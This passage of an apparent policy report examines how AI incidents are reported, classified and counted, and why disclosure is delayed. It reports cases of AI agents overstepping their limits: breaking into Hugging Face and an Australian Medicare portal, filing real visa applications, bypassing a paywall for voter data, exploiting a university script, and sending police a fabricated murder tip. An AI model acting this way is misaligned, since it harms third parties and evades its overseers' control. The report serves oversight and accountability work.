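5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbour arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly
7. require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would have made the biggest difference before July. The early notes appeared during a training run and the break-in happened during an evaluation, so a law that covered only products on the market would not have applied to either. The third would have addressed the limits OpenAI set on METR's investigation.

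The fourth would have helped Hugging Face identify the source of the attack. Gomez and colleagues describe another case, in which an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or model, so no law could have required anyone to report it.

Near-miss reporting needs a limit, because a regulator that received a report on every message between OpenAI's agents would learn very little. None of GovAI's seven recommendations is specifically about combining related reports, so they would work better together with Gomez and colleagues' fourth question.

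### One internal-use report for three regimes

Developers also have to report on risks before anything goes wrong. Large frontier developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's law and the EU code contain similar duties.

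The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has designed a single report that would satisfy all three. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, focuses on the weeks or months when only a company's own staff can use a new model. Anthropic, for instance, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

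Under this proposal, a developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer would describe the safeguards and the remaining risk, and argue that the model is safe to use, which makes the report a modest kind of safety case. Much of the report could be the same for every regulator, while details about insider threats, such as staff who might misuse a model, would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

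The underlying model of risk suits compound events unusually well because, in it, harm requires three risk factors together, along with at least one of two threat vectors, or routes to harm. A developer can therefore prevent the harm by reliably removing any one of the factors.

The developer still has to check whether the factors are independent, as with the safeguards in a safety case. A single change, such as the arrival of a more capable model, could cause all three factors at once, and a report that rated each one separately as "low" would not show this.

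Quarterly summaries may also come too late. Sixty days passed between the first stray note at OpenAI and the intrusion into Hugging Face, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries. The proposed trigger, a riskier model in internal use, would prompt reports sooner, but only for risks that come from the model. It might not prompt a new report if staff connected an existing model to a badly configured service.

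### The White House disclosure process

The US federal government has no comprehensive AI law, but it has begun to set up its own reporting channel. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, on 4 October 2026. Its leaders soon told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. The task force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

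Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is responsible for the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Two days later, however, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said the task force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

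The task force's first case shows how much the state laws leave out. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked the model. He thinks the case closely resembles the control incidents that three federal agencies defined in their voluntary guidance that month. The case would be unlikely to meet California's threshold because it caused no injury or major damage.

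A second Anthropic case shows why it matters when a deadline starts. One of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Under a rule like California's, which counts the deadline from discovery, a company can report an event more than two months later and still be on time. A compound event makes this worse, because each company may discover only its own part, at a different time.

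The federal process was still unfinished in December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies that had signed September's voluntary White House accord agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, gives no date for the incident-reporting system. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. If they include a separate federal form, a developer might have to report the same event to federal, California, New York and EU authorities, with four different deadlines and no shared case number.

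## Whether people classify the same event in the same way

A shared taxonomy would be of little use if staff at federal, state and EU authorities put the same event in different categories. Researchers measure how consistently people apply a taxonomy by having two or more coders label the same incidents without seeing each other's answers.

### How researchers measure agreement

The obvious measure is the share of incidents on which coders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents as either misuse or malfunction, and each uses both labels equally often. If they ignored the reports and guessed, they would both choose misuse for about 25 incidents and malfunction for another 25, and so agree on 50. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

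κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders actually agree on 80 incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A common convention calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings on a scale are close. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of coders. Researchers usually want an alpha above 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions, and treat values between 0.67 and 0.80 as good enough only for tentative ones.

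Kappa can be low when a label is rare, even if coders agree on most incidents, and compound events will probably be rare in most collections. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 incidents as compound, but have only two of those in common. They agree on 94 incidents, yet kappa is only about 0.37, because they would have agreed on about 90 by chance. The same problem arose in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), where coders agreed on 95 per cent of labels but kappa was only moderate. The paper recommends also reporting the percentage agreement and a measure that rare labels distort less, such as Gwet's AC1.

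In the example, the coders agreed on only two of the eight incidents that at least one of them marked, yet AC1 would be about 0.93, which looks excellent. The low agreement on marked incidents matters most to anyone who wants to count compound events.

### Published agreement figures

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, which is how the system, its operators or its users went wrong. Coders could mark a plausible worst case when a report did not confirm that harm had occurred, and kappa for that decision was 0.58. Coders disagreed most where categories overlap, such as improper and malicious use. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as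 provisional.

Agreement was lower in a pilot study for the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) into the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories and other schemes. Two experts independently labelled ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act and 0.31 for severity of harm. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the low agreement on severity is a concern because most reporting duties depend on how serious the harm was.

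Other studies report higher agreement. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tried their own taxonomy for AI security incidents on five cases, and their agreement index averaged 0.71. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for engineers who assigned each service outage to one of four root causes. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer agreed on all 20 incidents they both labelled.

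| Source | What coders decided | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main failure mode | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU risk level | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten types of harm | 10 incidents, 100 ratings | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
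| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Fields in a security taxonomy | 5 incidents | Index 0.65 to 0.78 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | One of four root causes | 31 outages | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | One of six classes of failure | 20 incidents | Kappa 1.00 |

The outage study had conditions that most incident databases lack. Its coders were engineers who chose from only four causes and used a rulebook that two raters had already tested and revised. The perfect score covers only 20 cases, so the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 per cent. The two coders also reached agreement partly by leaving out information. When a model invented legal citations, for example, both chose the class for legal liability over the one for hallucination, so the label records the consequence but not the cause.

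The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used a more careful process than most. CSET says its staff applied a detailed scheme to nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. AIID publishes some annotators' labels separately, so someone could calculate how often those annotators agreed, but neither organisation appears to have published a figure.

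CSET's scheme counts an event as AI harm only if an entity experienced harm that someone can link directly to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* include 82 incidents in information and communication, but only 59 of them meet CSET's definition. The word "directly" is hard to apply to a cascading failure. If an agent's wrong stock figure leads a purchasing program to over-order and a supplier to reschedule its factory, two careful annotators could disagree about where the direct link ends.

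### Language models as coders

The MIT pilot also tested eight language models, because people cannot carefully read every report as the number grows. The researchers compared each model's labels with those the two experts had agreed on after discussion. Several models did at least as well as the experts on severity, domain and cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' reasoning and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, it matched or exceeded the human figures on every taxonomy.

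This is encouraging, but the team developed the clarifications from errors on the same ten incidents. It still needs to test them on new ones, and plans to do so. The comparison also favours the models. If two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model with the same accuracy would match a correct consensus 80 per cent of the time. Since the experts reached only 0.31 on severity, a model could match them and still be unreliable.

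*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, where people had already classified the risks. GPT-4o chose the same domain as the human coders for 83 per cent of them, and many of its other answers were defensible. For instance, one entry described the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coders filed it under discrimination and GPT-4o chose misinformation, but privacy would have been just as reasonable.

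### Several labels and the links between them

Coders could avoid such arbitrary choices by applying every label that fits, but then they have more labels to disagree about. Suppose an event has five possible contributing conditions, and two coders agree 90 per cent of the time on whether each one contributed. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

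The five conditions form ten pairs. For each pair, the coders have to decide whether one condition caused the other, the two shared a cause, or they were unrelated. If they also agree on each pair 90 per cent of the time, their full descriptions will match in only about 21 per cent of cases (0.9¹⁵).

Researchers can count partial agreement between coders instead of requiring a complete match. One coder might attribute the July breach to unsolvable tasks, the shared package service and the missing filters, while another lists the package service, the missing filters and the mishandled alerts. They would agree on two of four conditions. Researchers still have to decide whether "poor isolation" and "shared package service" are the same condition, and how much an omitted condition should lower the agreement score.

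Jiao and colleagues avoid this by coding only the most immediate failure. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They code this failure as an unreliable model. They also mention that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded, and they attribute the incident's severity to that procedure, but their totals don't include it.

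In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) allowed each of 499 incidents to have several failure modes. For cases where people presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, the researchers recorded both the model's hallucination and the user's failure to check it, and noted that the harm required both. This is a simple compound event, but a reader has to learn from the text that both failures were necessary, because the two labels alone don't show it. The two coders discussed every disagreement until they agreed, which probably improved the labels but doesn't show how often other people would choose the same ones.

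Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, similarly allowed several mechanisms per incident when classifying a random sample of 200 incidents from AIID. In 48 cases the reports lacked the facts needed to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, so better training for coders would not have solved the problem.

There appear to be no published figures on how well people agree when they classify compound events, either on the conditions that combined or on the links between them. Most existing figures measure agreement on single labels, so agreement on compound events is probably lower.

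### What the classified data show and hide

Some patterns in the data are too large to result from coding errors. An AI Incident Database page shows 988 incidents labeled automatically using the MIT domains.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
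| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% |

The MIT tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and its top two domains are unchanged. In an older edition, the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributed 35 per cent of all incidents, but 57 per cent of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

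But these figures partly reflect what journalists and volunteers notice. Only about 2 per cent of the tracker's incidents happened before deployment, a category that would include events like the May notes between OpenAI's agents. Slow harms are also nearly absent. An older edition had no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its severity scale misses harms that build up over many events. Each incident also gets only one domain, so readers can't tell from the totals which risks tend to occur together.

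The labels can also change between editions. The share of incidents rated "high risk" under the EU AI Act fell from 35 per cent in the older edition to 26 per cent in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current one. The drop could come from new incidents, changes to the classifier, or both.

Rao and colleagues compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers expect. They collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or copies. 2,672 cards had unique text about risks. The team used GPT-4o to sort the risks described by developers and the incidents in AIID into the MIT domains, and compared them with the risks described by researchers in the MIT repository.

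| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up 44 per cent of the risks developers mentioned but 27 per cent of incidents, while technical failures made up 37 per cent of the risks mentioned and 24 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation.

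The evidence for this is stronger for developers than for researchers. Researchers' 17 per cent for malicious use is not far below the 22 per cent in AIID, which news coverage may inflate. But the developers' percentages count copied text every time it appears, so a few popular templates could strongly affect them. A developer who warns that a video model "outputs realistic faces" has described a capability that could contribute to many harms, but not the circumstances in which it would become dangerous.

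Security experts' priorities also differ from the incident record. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks from language models with a ranking based on incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the incident ranking they came twelfth and second. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance. An injected prompt may leave few signs that a reporter could notice, so the difference doesn't show that the experts are wrong.

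### Reports without a denominator

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 109 incident numbers added to AIID between February and April 2026, and Atherton's next count found 148 over the following three months. This 36 per cent increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became, because some entries describe older events, and people may also have used AI more or reported more of what went wrong.

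To calculate a rate, analysts have to divide the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm, also called exposure. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If an incident database receives 50 reports about AI agents in one year and 100 in the next, the increase could have at least four explanations.

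| | Tasks | Harms per million tasks | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Second year, if reporting improved | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Second year, if agents became more dangerous | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Second year, if agents became safer but use quadrupled | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 50% | 100 |

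Reports double in the second and third rows although the rate of harm stays the same, and in the last row although it halves. A regulator who saw only the final column could not tell whether to tighten the rules.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and exposure separately. They call a trend "escalating" if both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. They do not classify a trend when the evidence is too weak. Comparing two years removes some reporting bias if the share of harms that people report stays about the same.

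Their example shows how unreliable the harm count itself can be. They searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from 12 entries. Six concerned individual people, so nearly all of the total came from the other six, which were three safety tests and three composite reports. One of those reports drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. Much of the apparent increase may therefore reflect newly published estimates.

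Self-driving cars are easier to monitor because regulators can count crashes per million miles. Santoro finds hospitals much harder because exposure could be counted in outputs of an AI system, decisions it informs, or patient visits in which it is active. Suppose AI contributes to three injuries during 1,000 visits, each with 300 outputs and ten AI-assisted decisions. The rate is 1 per 100,000 outputs, 3 per 10,000 decisions or 3 per 1,000 visits. All three rates are correct, but comparing one hospital's rate per output with another's rate per visit would be misleading.

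Exposure is even harder to define when systems interact, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. A thousand agents can form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 agents can form 1,999,000, about four times as many. If every pair is equally likely to cause harm, doubling the number of agents will roughly quadruple the harm. An analyst who divided the harm by the number of agents would conclude that each agent had become twice as dangerous, although none had changed.

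Counting pairs is also an incomplete measure, since many agents never meet and some harms require a large group. OpenAI's July message board could count as one exposure (one board), about 1,200 (one per agent), 719,400 (one per possible pair), or more than 70,000 (one per message or file). OpenAI had the logs to calculate all of these, but when agents from different companies interact, each company can usually count only its own agents.

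## Whether developers will report candidly

Usually only the company running an AI agent has the agent's logs. Any count of agent incidents therefore depends on how hard that company looks and how much it is willing to disclose. A candid report can lead to lawsuits, help attackers and make a company look worse than rivals that say nothing. Yet in some of the best-documented cases of 2026, most of the delay in reporting came before the company had noticed anything wrong.

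### Delays in detection, notification and publication

A report may be late because the company was slow to notice the event, tell the people affected, or tell the public. The cases that Anthropic published on 9 October 2026 show why these delays need to be measured separately.

In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

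According to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. Anthropic says it notified the police on 8 October, after a technical review, according to the Japanese site @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The police say they met the company on the 8th, so the two accounts may refer to different contacts.

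Reports disagree on the dates of the 20 visa applications. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts them between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as dating 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. The White House says Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Depending on which dates are right, most of the forms could have gone unnoticed for a month or two, or for more than a year. PJ Media paraphrases the official, so the 2025 date could be the outlet's mistake.

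| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 or 10 days | 1 or 2 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Disputed | Roughly one to two weeks | About a day |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | About two weeks |
| Three companies breached in May (Google) | Not known | Not known | Not known, but about four months from breach to confirmation |

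In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The delay was 83 days by Australian dates. The widely quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

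OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September. A law requiring OpenAI to notify the agency sooner would not have shortened this part of the delay, but an agreed emergency contact might have.

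TechRadar gives only the total for Google. Without the date of detection, an outsider can't tell whether the company needed better monitoring or a stricter duty to notify the victims.

Slow detection accounts for 72 of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police, and perhaps 54 of the 83 days in Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, doesn't shorten the time to detection. Regulators could also set a deadline for reviewing the logs of any test with internet access. If Anthropic had reviewed its July logs within 30 days and then taken the same nine days to notify the police, it would have told them by 26 August.

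Delay can also destroy evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. If Services Australia had followed that practice, it would have had two days of the relevant logs left when it took the portal offline. Google's victims would probably have lost their logs before the company confirmed the breaches.

### Quick reports and complete ones

Anthropic hurried its first search for incidents and missed one. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the scan missed a batch containing a fourth break-in, from January.

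Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) says the company blamed pressure to publish quickly, which had led it to rely on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach had the opposite problem. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He added that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and then sends regular updates.

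A short first notice, corrected later, would have suited both cases if it had stated which logs the company had searched and how. Without those details, readers could mistake three known incidents for a complete count.

Outsiders also have to trust the company's date of discovery, which may be later than its first warning. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner Irregular saw unusual network traffic before 23 July, and said that Anthropic's first reply had not answered this question. At OpenAI, staff had handled an alert about the message board more than three weeks before the company identified the Hugging Face breach. A report should therefore give both the date of the first warning and the date the company understood it.

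### Liability and legal privilege

A useful incident report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Developers face a real risk of litigation. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. California's later suit relies partly on what the state describes as OpenAI's own admissions.

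Companies may put lawyers in charge of investigating an incident. In the US, legal privilege can keep a lawyer's advice out of court, and a related rule protects documents prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm commission a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020, a court ordered the bank to give the report to plaintiffs, partly because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons. A cautious lawyer could conclude that investigators should write less down and share their findings with fewer people.

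Lawmakers could instead protect the report and leave the facts open to discovery, as a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure does. Under that law, plaintiffs cannot use a company's required report to the government as evidence, and the company does not give up privilege by filing it. Plaintiffs can still demand the logs and question staff. A similar rule for AI would remove one reason for developers to write vague reports, and plaintiffs could still prove negligence by other means.

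### Trade secrets and competition law

An account of an agent's behaviour may reveal an unreleased model, a training method or the design of a monitoring system. OpenAI's limits on METR's investigation of the July breach may have been reasonable, but they prevented outsiders from checking some of the main claims.

An independent reviewer can examine the secret material and publish conclusions that omit it. Anthropic and METR have an initial eight-week agreement that they can extend, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement was useful almost at once, because preparing the transcripts exposed the error in the company's search. But a developer that invites a reviewer can refuse to renew the agreement. A legal right of access would make the reviewer less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

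Competition law is a less convincing obstacle. Competitors take a legal risk if they discuss prices or jointly decide when to launch products, and a meeting about incidents could turn to whether everyone should delay a model. But the Frontier Model Forum's members already share safety information, and in 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that a similar practice, sharing cyber threat information, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed.

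The same authorities could issue a statement about AI incidents. Companies could then report past events, technical causes and remedies to an independent body, leaving out prices, customers and launch dates. This would settle most ordinary cases, but an agreement to pause training together would still need separate legal advice.

### Dangerous technical detail

Some facts that help defenders would also help attackers. In another of the October cases, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script that returned whatever file anyone requested, used it to obtain the script's source code, and exploited a weakness in that code to do the calculation on the university's server. Until the university repaired the script, attackers could have used a full public report to do the same. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic kept most of the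 organisations anonymous, at their request and to protect their systems.

This is a good reason to withhold details from the public, but not from the owner of the system. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. The Medicare breach was not among the six. A slower public account was defensible, but OpenAI had known about a hole in a government server for at least 29 days without telling the agency that ran it.

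Security researchers have a workable convention of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker, commonly allowing 90 days for a repair, and then publishing. AI developers could notify the affected party at once and publish a short notice without the party's name or the method. They would release the rest after the repair or on a fixed date, whichever came first. Without a fixed date, an owner that never repaired its system could keep the report secret indefinitely.

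### Reputation

Anthropic voluntarily widened its search and published cases it considered minor. It then had to answer for a false murder tip in the same month it filed for a stock market listing. A rival that had not searched its logs would have had nothing to publish. If journalists and customers compare companies by the number of incidents they disclose, developers that search less may look safer.

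Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring every large developer to run the same search and publish how many records it covered alongside the results. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts and four in 481 million records give very different impressions, although the four include the original three. The two rates would still not be directly comparable, because the second search covered much more than the cybersecurity tests examined in the first.

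One company's disclosure can also prompt others to check for similar incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its logs after the Hugging Face incident, and Matias and Zhang note that other developers soon identified similar events that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The first company to disclose suffers most of the embarrassment, while the whole industry benefits. This is a common argument for making reporting mandatory, and OpenAI's Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support such a requirement for breaches.

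Victims worry about their reputations too. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. In Georgia, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts. Anthropic told the state and the White House about the incident roughly three weeks before it became public, according to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*. An unnamed source told Axios that federal officials had urged the state to disclose it, without success. A public notice should therefore not require the victim's permission, although the victim may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

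### Duplicate duties and events that nobody sees whole

Duplicate reporting duties can accumulate, as they have in cybersecurity. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. With that many requirements, a small team could spend the first day of an emergency working out which agencies to notify.

A common core report would reduce this work. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome. They also want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Reducing the burden alone would not stop a company's staff from deciding that an embarrassing event falls just below the reporting threshold.

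Even an honest report can be incomplete. The State Department could see 20 incomplete applications, but not the failed practice form that had led the model to the real website. Anthropic had the transcript, but only the department could check how the forms had affected its systems. TechRadar similarly says that a developer may know what an agent requested, while the business using the agent knows what the request changed.

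Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which can leave its developer with no record of how it was used. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, in which models running on local machines powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the victims might be the only people able to report it.

Reports therefore need to come from several sources. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. Pesticide reporting in the US draws on farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies, because a farmer may see the spraying while a doctor sees only the illness. A victim of an AI incident should be able to open a record without knowing which model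 was involved, and the developer should be able to add to it later.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

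The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in April 1976, 16 months after the crash.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for details before removing anything that would identify the person. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

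If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the reporter has a second, limited protection. The agency can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if all these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it

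The system has received about two million reports, and NASA uses them to send safety alerts to people who can fix a problem. This is strong evidence that professionals will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. The number of reports doesn't show how many crashes the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is.

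Pilots file reports voluntarily, partly because the FAA controls their licences and can waive a penalty in return. No US agency licenses frontier developers, so none can make an equivalent offer. SAFE, the exchange proposed by technology companies, also prioritises learning over blame, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, but it can't bind a regulator or a court.

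The comparison also fails because an individual pilot reports a single mistake, whereas a developer may run thousands of agents at once and could use up a once-in-five-years waiver in an afternoon. Aviation's model would suit individual staff better. An OpenAI engineer who had misjudged the June alert might have reported the mistake to a neutral body before the company was ready to speak.

### A common format in finance

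A bank operating in several countries may have to report the same cyberattack to several supervisors. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, described these fragmented requirements in 2021. It proposed a common format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), in 2023 and published the final version in April 2025.

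FIRE defines common data items for the reporter, the incident, its impact and its closure. Banks can use the same structure for an initial, an intermediate and a final report, adding facts as they learn them. Authorities decide which optional items to request, and a machine-readable version lets their software exchange the reports. Reporting in stages would suit AI incidents well, because developers rarely know the cause on the first day.

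The FSB's format, FIRE, took about four years from the first report to publication, and it's too early to tell whether it has improved reporting. The FSB cannot compel anyone to use it. National authorities can require it from the banks they supervise, but some already have their own forms. The EU's rules for digital resilience in finance, which have applied since January 2025, include separate templates and a first deadline of 24 hours or less. Banks will have more forms to fill in if authorities add FIRE without retiring older ones.

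Banks also had supervisors, licences and reporting departments before FIRE existed. AI developers deal with newer agencies that are still deciding what to ask for. This could help, since there are fewer old forms to replace, but fewer officials have the power to require a new one. FIRE mostly concerns disruption to a financial firm's own operations or its suppliers', whereas an AI developer may need to report harm to an unrelated party's server.

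### Shared terms and files in medicine

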